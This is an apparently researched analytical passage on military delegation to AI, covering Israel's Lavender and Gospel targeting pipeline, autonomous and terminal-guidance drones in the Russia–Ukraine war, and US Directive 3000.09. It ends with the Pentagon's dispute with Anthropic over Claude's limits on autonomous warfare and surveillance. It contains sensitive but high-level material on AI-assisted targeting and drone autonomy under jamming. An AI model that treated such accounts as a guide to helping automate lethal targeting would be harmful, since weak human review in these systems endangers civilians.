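The general theory holds that a ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer machines. China appears to fit, given its purges, its military's criticism of its own commanders, and its enthusiasm for AI. Procurement also gives some support, since a military that buys a technology probably intends to use it. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA is building prototypes on short timelines and looking for advanced American-designed chips. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the Chinese company DataExa counts the PLA's ground force among its customers and launched a military AI agent called MilClaw in March 2026. This does not show that the ground force bought MilClaw, or what its officers are allowed to use it for.

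The PLA's motive for pursuing AI is harder to establish. CW Pakistan's article attributes this interest to officers' lack of battle experience and reluctance to take responsibility for decisions, but cites no source. The timing also suggests that the purges were not the original cause, since command automation dates from 1973 and Xi was already urging faster intelligentization in 2017. Chinese writers give other reasons that would apply under any government, mainly catching up with the United States and handling more data than a staff can read. Wang and colleagues find that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ markedly from those of other militaries.

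Distrust of officers' competence would lead to different AI systems than distrust of their loyalty. A ruler who thinks his battalion commanders are inexperienced can give them better advice and more training. If he fears they will disobey or turn on him, he has reason to take the firing decision away from them or have headquarters control their weapons remotely. The command systems that Chinese researchers describe mostly advise commanders, so they fit doubts about competence better than doubts about loyalty. Plans for swarms and automatic weapon assignment would reduce reliance on soldiers, but the stated reasons for them are speed, numbers and cost.

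A ruler worried mainly about loyalty should also worry about whether military AI is "politically reliable", but Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making it so. Civilian authorities do regulate what AI may generate, including content that insults the PLA. The PLA may assume that any system it adopts will be reliable, or it may discuss the matter in secret.

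## Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza

Most evidence about Chinese military AI concerns plans and simulated trials, but Israel has used AI-assisted targeting in a long war, and some of the people who ran it have described what they did. Israel also differs from China in both regime type and command centralization, since it has an elected government and its ground forces have a reputation for mission command. Its best-known systems are Lavender, which deals with people, and the Gospel, which deals with buildings. Nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from anonymous soldiers or from the Israeli army, and the two accounts conflict.

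### From data to strike

The first detailed account of Lavender came from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site. Together with later reports, it suggests this sequence:

1. **Collection.** Intelligence units gather data on Gaza's residents. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) lists drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements among the Gospel's sources.
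2. **Classification.** Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, infers that people first specify the attributes of a militant and the software then finds everyone who fits. The Gospel seems to link a suspect to places that recur in reports about him, which would often include his family's home.
3. **Review.** An intelligence officer checks the recommendation.
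4. **Location.** A tracking system called Where's Daddy? detects when the man enters his family's home.
5. **Planning.** Staff choose a munition and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. Another tool, Fire Factory, reportedly combines part of this work with target development.
6. **Decision.** A commander approves the strike.

People therefore intervened when they told the software what to look for, and again at the review, planning and decision stages. The dispute is about how much they did at each stage.

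Speed was an early motive. Abraham quotes a 2021 book by a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The general wanted a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

### What the reported figures mean

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They knew it made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to an armed group. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the target was a man.

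According to Ynet, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate, after which the army approved extensive use of the system. The 10 per cent error rate must refer to names on the list, because wrongly marking a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people would have made the list several times longer. On that reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly marked.

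The error rate among the names added last can also be higher than the average. Elliott reports that Unit 8200 loosened the search criteria early in the war. In a hypothetical example, strict criteria might produce 10,000 names with 3 per cent wrong, and looser criteria 37,000 with 10 per cent wrong. The 27,000 additional names would then include 3,400 errors, a rate of nearly 13 per cent. It is unclear whether the unit took its sample before or after the change.

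At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking that each target was male would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a fighter, but not a male teacher or aid worker it had misidentified in the same way.

The army's announcements confirm the pace of the bombing, but not the quality of the review. Elliott cites 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, giving each about 17 minutes per target, and doubts that they could sustain careful work at that rate. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a published reply that a lawyer need not review every file, especially in a large war, and that technology can reduce harm to civilians. He also criticized Elliott for relying on unnamed sources.

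### The military's account

In a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later review the recommendations and sometimes reject them.

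The military issued another denial after the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, opened in September 2026. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists the military's seven points. The military says AI has never "independently" selected targets. It says intelligence officers identify them, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide. This is narrower than the 2024 denial, since software can predict who is a militant without independently selecting a target. The denial may have changed only because the military was answering different allegations.

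The military also argued that the film's interviewees knew mostly about the early, intelligence stages of a longer process. This objection is reasonable, because a 20-second check would matter less if someone else later examined the evidence thoroughly. But Abraham's source said the 20 seconds were the review before he authorized a bombing, and Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the figure.

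Elliott thinks the military and the soldiers may both be largely right, with the military describing how the tools and procedures are supposed to work and the soldiers describing how people used them under pressure. Some of the military's points fit this reading because they cover only what its "binding directives" permit, not what officers did.

The IDF says that nobody can verify who the interviewees in the film *NAZA* are or whether they took part in the events they describe. Yuval Abraham directed the film with Rachel Szor, and they explain in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and published some of the testimony in earlier articles. The film is therefore not wholly independent confirmation of Abraham's reporting.

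Outside organizations have criticized Israel's use of these systems, but the facts remain unsettled. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis finding that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

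### How much deciding was left

Both sides agree that a person formally approved each strike. Lavender and the Gospel therefore count as decision support, the lowest of the four degrees, below a Patriot battery in automatic mode. But the officers told Abraham that they treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish prediction from judgment, and officers reviewing targets may have done little of either. If they accepted every man on the list, they left the prediction to the software. An interviewee in *NAZA* said that fixed allowances replaced judgment about harm, with 20 civilians allowed for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. If that is true, the officer reviewing a file had little left to weigh. The military says its directives never automatically authorized strikes on the basis of such numbers. If commanders did weigh each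 case afresh, they kept an important part of the decision, even where the identification was hasty.

Fixed allowances for civilian deaths would also mean that much of the lost discretion went to other people, because whoever wrote a rule permitting 20 deaths made that judgment. The software would have taken over only the identification of suspects, and perhaps of their homes.

Time pressure explains less here than it did for Patriot crews facing an apparent missile. The army might have had to act soon after a suspected junior militant came home, but it could have checked his identity days before.

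Much of the hurry came from demand for large numbers of targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange reported in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told ministers that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they had not hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. By 10 November the army reported 15,000 strikes, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

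Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing, and that AI gave them the means and an appearance of legality. Israel rejects the accusation. The exchange between Netanyahu and Halevi supports only the narrower conclusion that political leaders wanted more strikes than the existing procedure could supply. It doesn't show what they would have done without the software. Netanyahu reportedly went on to say "I don't care about targets" and told Halevi to bring down buildings, so the bombing might have been just as heavy but based on less intelligence.

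### Central thresholds, local care

The reports describe a more centralized use of Lavender than mission command, under which units might have set their own standards for how certain to be and how much harm to accept. Unit 8200 chose the criteria and loosened them. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had previously reserved assassination for senior operatives it had assessed thoroughly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted through Israel's rules of engagement.

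This fits the prediction that targeting software will spread fastest where headquarters sets the thresholds. It is weaker evidence about mission command in general, because intelligence and air force staffs handled much of this work. Israel's reputation for mission command rests on its ground forces, and a military can give tank companies wide freedom while running its bombing campaign centrally.

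Officers apparently controlled how carefully they checked targets. One officer usually spent 20 seconds on each, but a colleague with the same list could presumably have taken ten minutes. Comparing rejection rates between teams would give better evidence of whether some of them still exercised real judgment.

### Israel as an apparent counterexample

Democratic accountability might limit this kind of delegation by making civilian deaths politically damaging to leaders. The closest research concerns precision weapons more broadly. In *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, Bales and Mutschler (2025) argue that autocracies use such weapons to attack civilians deliberately, because state-controlled media and limits on political participation protect rulers from the consequences at home. They argue that democracies tend to use the same weapons with more restraint.

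Their main case is the air campaign of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Yemen. Their later essay, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, cites more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022, over a third of which hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and water works. When the same two air forces flew in the American-led coalition in Syria, using American targeting rules and intelligence, they aimed more narrowly at military targets.

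The comparison is useful because it holds regime type constant, but the two wars had different enemies and aims. It also shows the effect of supervision by a democratic ally, which is different from accountability to a country's own voters. Finally, it concerns whom states attack, which doesn't show how much they delegate to software, since a government could kill many civilians without software or protect them while delegating a great deal to it.

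Bales and Mutschler maintain that Israel's bombing of Gaza does not contradict their argument, although it seems to. They point to weakening restraints on Netanyahu's government and to V-Dem's reclassification of Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. They think this erosion may help explain why civilian deaths became less of a political constraint, but they also acknowledge the trauma of 7 October 2023 and Hamas's use of dense urban areas. They do not equate Israel with Russia, since Israeli operations still involve legal language and some measures to protect civilians.

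This answer is plausible but hard to test. If observers count a democracy as eroded whenever it fails to show restraint, no case could refute the theory. V-Dem's classification partly avoids this problem because it is based on institutions, not conduct in war. But V-Dem first placed Israel in the lower category for 2023, the year the war began, so the erosion, the shock of the attack and the large-scale use of Lavender all came in the same year. The erosion also can't explain why Israel first developed AI targeting. The Conversation traces talk of an Israeli "AI war" back to 2021, when V-Dem still classified Israel as a liberal democracy.

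It is therefore safest to classify Israel as an electoral democracy with weakening restraints. Gaza's residents cannot vote against the Israeli government that is at war with them, and Israelis who had just suffered a massacre had reason to demand a forceful response. In the exchange between Netanyahu, the elected leader, and Halevi, the general, Netanyahu pressed for more bombing and Halevi cited a procedure as an obstacle.

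Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, also found that regime type predicted less than they had expected. They compared Lavender with five surveillance and policing systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, they found regulatory gaps and users whose poor compliance made human oversight ineffective. Centralized systems in military and security institutions often escaped formal oversight altogether. Lavender was the only one of the six that helped choose targets for bombing, so the study is better evidence about weak oversight than about delegation in war.

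### Disclosure without much correction

The disclosures continued through 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 a United Nations special rapporteur reported that the Israeli military had developed Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? to produce lists of targets. According to *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), she also named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies whose services supported Israel's operations. In the documentary *NAZA*, officers described targeting with data from thousands of hacked phones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, they said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike.

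Israeli journalists could investigate and publish all this, which would be very difficult in China or Russia. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, threatened legal action against those involved in the film. Netanyahu promised a law to revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames soldiers. The domestic security service asked the army whether it was investigating the film, but the army had not decided because its officials had not yet seen it.

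The military says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Yet Israel had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 2023, according to Owen (2026), in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*. Israel did say it changed its rules of engagement for soldiers on the ground after troops harmed civilians at aid distribution centres, so exposure can sometimes lead to a correction. But the military's answer about the targeting software was essentially the same in October 2026 as in April 2024, that people make the decisions.

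## Autonomous drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Israeli officers could usually have spent longer checking a name, but Russian and Ukrainian drone pilots have no time when their screens go blank a few hundred metres from a truck. The two armies fight over the same ground with similar drones and jam each other's radios, so the war allows a fairer comparison of two political systems than most wars do. The comparison is still imperfect because V-Dem counts wartime Ukraine as an electoral autocracy, but Ukrainians can put pressure on their leaders in ways that Russians can't. In summer 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky fired his defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and after street protests he also fired the top general who had feuded with Fedorov.

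### What jamming does to a piloted drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to a pilot some kilometres away, who steers it by radio. A jammer disrupts this link with radio noise, and the pilot may lose the video, the controls or both. Distance and terrain can also break the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without its pilot. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and if the link fails, software keeps steering towards it. Let *j* be the chance that the link fails on the final approach, *a* the chance that a pilot with a working link hits the target, and *g* the chance that the software hits it. Then:

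*hit rate without guidance = (1 − j)a*

*hit rate with guidance = (1 − j)a + jg*

Guidance software raises a drone's hit rate by *jg*, where *j* is the share of flights on which jamming cuts the pilot's link and *g* is the software's hit rate on those flights. The gain is zero without jamming and grows as jamming gets worse. If the link fails on 70 per cent of flights, pilots with a working link hit half their targets, and the software hits 70 per cent of its targets when the link fails, then the software raises the overall hit rate from 15 to 64 per cent, regardless of the launching country's regime type.

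Those numbers are invented, but estimates from the war are similar. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates an improvement from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) gives a higher starting point of 30–50 per cent and a similar result of about 80 per cent. The CSIS study relied partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures.

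Terminal guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Jamming that starts before the drone reaches its target area creates pressure to delegate more, because the pilot never sees a target to mark. Someone can program a building's coordinates before launch, but the software has to find a moving target such as a truck.

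An army can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) points out that the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, and Horowitz told Schneider that it can be cut. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to use autonomous drones, but they aren't the only option.

### Ukrainian drones

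Ukrainian firms often sell guidance as a separate module, a chip with software and sometimes a camera, which soldiers can fit to many kinds of drone. CSIS found in early 2025 that such software recognized targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and that people still decided whether to attack. But a pilot who approves an attack may have relied on the software to find the target as well as to steer the drone. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) quotes a description of AI marking a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not even see.

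In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Public figures do not show how close Ukraine came to that goal. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that in June 2026 pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight.

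A month later, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described "autonomous" drones attacking Russian supply lines and pictured the Hornet, an American design. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* is more cautious. It reports that a pilot flies the Hornet using two cameras, but that the drone can apparently fly itself over occupied territory. Zelensky said that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometres quadrupled between February and April 2026, but this figure does not separate Hornets from other weapons.

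Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Around mid-2024, ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy, who described the test, as saying that the drones had no connection to a person and "everything it sees will be killed". The test was a one-off, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed two months after the news broke. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov described another self-targeting drone, which Ukraine had used in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced.

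### Russian drones

Russian operators also choose the target in most attacks that use AI. The Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, has software that follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The software doesn't classify the object, so the operator has to lock onto the right one. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya includes this software. The more sophisticated Lancet costs about $50,000, compared with roughly $300 for the first Molniyas. One Lancet operator said that for the final approach he could switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job".

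The V2U seems to go further. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found computers able to run AI software but none of the communication equipment an operator would need to control the drones. The V2Us flew through jamming, selected targets and seemed to coordinate using visual markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. *Defining Autonomy*, which she co-wrote later in 2026, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The later paper uses a stricter standard, under which a weapon would receive only a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack. A V2U that picks its own targets is still an autonomous weapon, even if it doesn't meet that standard.

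On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it chose its own target. The target was most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognize, but it hit a wall instead. People had therefore decided to attack a civilian site before the software chose a target there, and a human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people.

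The table compares these drones with the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone described by ISW (2025). Bondar reported the Russian launch figures.

| Drone | What the software does | What people decide | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones with AI modules | Recognizes a target and steers the last stretch | Whether to attack it | 10,000 ordered in 2024; about a million sought for 2025 |
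| Ukrainian self-targeting drones | Chooses the target | Where to send the drone | Tests in 2024 and in Crimea |
| Lancet (Russia) | Refines the final approach | The target, and whether to use the AI | About 400 launches in September 2025 |
| Molniya-2 (Russia) | Follows a target after lock-on | The target | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 |
| Tyuvik (Russia) | Steers to the target | The target | Serial production announced in May 2025 |
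| V2U (Russia) | Navigates and apparently chooses the target | Launch, and presumably the area and kinds of target | In combat; numbers unknown |
| Molniya without an antenna (Russia) | Chooses a target at a set location | The location and kinds of target | Tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |

### Working out what a drone chose

Nobody outside can watch a drone choose a target, so investigators infer it from several kinds of evidence:

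- **The processor.** Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in Russia's new Monochrome missile and said only that it "may indicate" AI, in Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026). The same kind of computer flies in the German-made Vector reconnaissance drones that Ukraine uses, whose maker says it keeps people in charge of final decisions. A missile may also use a computer just to navigate. American Tomahawks were already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, point out.
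- **No antenna or radio signal.** This makes a remote pilot unlikely, but a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one either.
- **The code.** Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images and the kinds of target the drone had learned to attack. This is the strongest kind of evidence on the list, though it shows what the drone could choose, not what it chose on that flight.
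- **The flight path.** Lancet's manufacturer credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had steered it all the way.

Both sides also have reasons to mislead. Ukraine benefits if its allies see Russia as reckless with AI, and most of the evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the published report did not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Companies exaggerate too. Russia's Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it ever fielded one.

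Evidence about Ukraine's own drones is more limited because it comes mostly from officials and manufacturers, who decide what to disclose. The 2024 test became public only two years later. By contrast, Ukraine publishes what it finds in Russian wreckage, so Russia may look further ahead than it is.

### Many buyers and a few state favourites

Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone. CSIS found that, without a written strategy, a shared goal of getting soldiers out of direct combat guided purchases. Soldiers can order weapons from a website that Kramer compares to Amazon, so each unit can choose the drones that suit its part of the front. Volunteers who began labelling battlefield video in 2022 became a defence ministry team. The ministry now lets approved firms train their software on its data, but they can't take the data away.

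The ministry also centralizes some things. It increasingly requires drones to connect to Delta, the army's shared battlefield map. Fedorov says that under him, drones and other technological weapons rose from 60 to 90 per cent of weapons spending. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces.

Older commanders resisted Fedorov's plans, and some called them naive. He criticized infantry assaults that caused heavy casualties and blamed defence lobbyists for his dismissal. This is probably the most visible recent clash between Ukraine's new methods and its older military habits. But the dispute was about tactics, contracts and political rivalry, so it does not show that commanders with Soviet habits leave fewer decisions to drones.

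Russia looks much more centralized on paper. Presidential decrees set targets for AI and drones, and in February 2026 President Putin created an AI commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service. Since 2024, the defence ministry has also run Rubicon, a centre with its own specialized drone units.

Russia's most successful cheap drone, the Molniya, nevertheless came from outside this system. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed it in garages, and the state paid for mass production and assigned a company to oversee it only after the drone had worked at the front. Defence minister Andrei Belousov praised such "garage-level" work. Private schools train many of the pilots. Kronshtadt, which relied on government contracts, was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025.

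Both armies thus combine local improvisation with central funding, and differ mainly in how they handle successful designs. Russia mass-produces a few, so its soldiers receive terminal guidance as standard equipment in each Molniya. Ukraine spreads its orders across many firms, and its units have more say in which software they use. In principle, this gives Ukrainian junior officers more control over how much they delegate to AI. Evidence of how they use that control would have to come from the units themselves, and little of it is public.

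### Regime, command, manpower or supply

Regime type does little to explain terminal guidance, which both countries adopted for the same reason. It might explain why Russia seems more willing to use drones that choose their own targets. *Defining Autonomy* describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind the West, and Bondar finds that it kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. But Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon in early 2025, and instructions to destroy everything in sight do not suggest tight democratic restraint. Ukraine may have been more careful about where it ran tests, since its known tests were at the front and in Crimea, and no reports have linked them to civilian deaths.

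Ukrainian public opinion seems to favour replacing soldiers with machines. In a July 2026 poll, 72 per cent of Ukrainians opposed the firing of Fedorov, the best-known advocate of replacing front-line soldiers with robots, though they may have supported him for other reasons. Still, concern about casualties can favour autonomy in Ukraine in a way it did not for American drones over Pakistan. The American pilots were safe, but drone pilots near the front in Ukraine are prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot removes that risk.

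There is no sign that Moscow adopted autonomous drones because it distrusted its soldiers. If it wanted to stop depending on pilots, it would have little reason to let private schools train so many. Russia's apparent lead in self-targeting drones fits the prediction that a centralized army will delegate more to AI, but the lead is small and uncertain, and the Molniya's origins make it a poor example of central control.

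Ukraine has the stronger motive to automate its drones because Russia has far more soldiers. A single FPV strike can require three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so the software saves training time as well as lives. Yet Ukraine doesn't appear to be ahead in autonomous weapons, which suggests that manpower isn't the deciding factor.

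Supply probably affects the number of drones more than the willingness to delegate. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, and American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors among them. Nvidia does not sell its small computer in Russia, but resellers offer it widely for a few hundred dollars. That is cheap for a Lancet but could double the price of a basic Molniya, which may be why the ordinary Molniya uses simpler software. Ukraine faces Chinese export restrictions and a shortage of money. Its drone commander, Robert Brovdi, told AP (2026) that his forces could hit seven times as many military targets in Crimea if allied funds arrived faster.

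The two countries also learn from each other, which weakens any comparison between them. Engineers can copy captured hardware within weeks, and Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to slow copying. When both sides adopt similar guidance, they may have developed it independently, or one may have copied the other. Comparing units within each army would help more, especially if some faced heavy jamming and others could rely on their radios or fibre-optic cable. If jamming is the main cause of automation, the units with reliable links should leave more of the attack to their pilots.

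## American rules on military AI and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States has remained a democracy since it wrote its main policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, so its record can show how delegation changes without a switch between democracy and autocracy. However, the checks on its government have weakened, according to V-Dem's scores for 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the courts and Congress became involved.

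### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Biden administration rewrote it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not say what level is appropriate. A commander who understands a weapon and sends it into an area where he expects only enemy tanks may satisfy the rule without seeing the tank the weapon hits.

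Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff takes part both times. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Guided weapons that attack only targets a person has selected | Exempt |
| Supervised defences of crewed ships, vehicles and bases against fast or massed attacks, such as Aegis and Patriot | Exempt if they target objects and not people |
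| Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles | Exempt if they target objects and not people |
| Non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers | Exempt |
| Other autonomous weapons | Required twice, though the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need |

The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote it, told Schneider that it mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. In his view, the law of war and separate rules on the use of force keep people responsible in battle, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone.

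Schneider asked how much these rules were worth if a defence secretary ignored the law and nobody independent was left to inspect his department. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to work with the Pentagon at all, and was not specific to autonomous weapons. That is a fair point about the law of war, but the directive is the main American rule written specifically for such weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

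The 2023 version was still Pentagon policy in July 2026, when Tan argued that its definitions needed updating. Other policies were changing faster. In June, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

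### The 2023 political declaration

In February 2023 the State Department also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, most of them democracies, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and train people to recognize automation bias. They also promise to test systems throughout their service life and make sure they can be switched off if they behave unexpectedly.

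The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Like the directive, it permits autonomous weapons. It shows which standards the American government was willing to endorse in public, and other governments could cite it if Washington later abandoned those standards.

### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

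That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

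The Pentagon held that the government should decide how to use its tools within the law and that no supplier should have a veto. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute similarly objected to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of essential technology.

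Anthropic had little control over how the military used Claude. Its limits on that use existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically, see what the military asked Claude to do, or change a model after delivering it. It did shape the model's behaviour in training, and this later became the government's strongest argument.

Horowitz thought the dispute was unnecessary. He told Schneider that the Pentagon was not trying to build autonomous weapons around large language models, which were unsuited to the job and unlikely to pass its own review. A model that runs only in a remote data centre could not control such a weapon, which has to work without a connection. If he is right, the two sides were arguing about possible future uses, so the dispute is good evidence about who sets the limits on military AI but weak evidence about how much the Pentagon delegated to it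 at the time.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- **24 February 2026.** Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which might let him compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits.
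- **26 February.** Amodei refused in public.
- **27 February.** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in military systems created a supply chain risk.

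The two threats of 24 February were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

In a four-page memo giving the official reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press and had questioned how the military used its technology in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

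### Two courts and two laws

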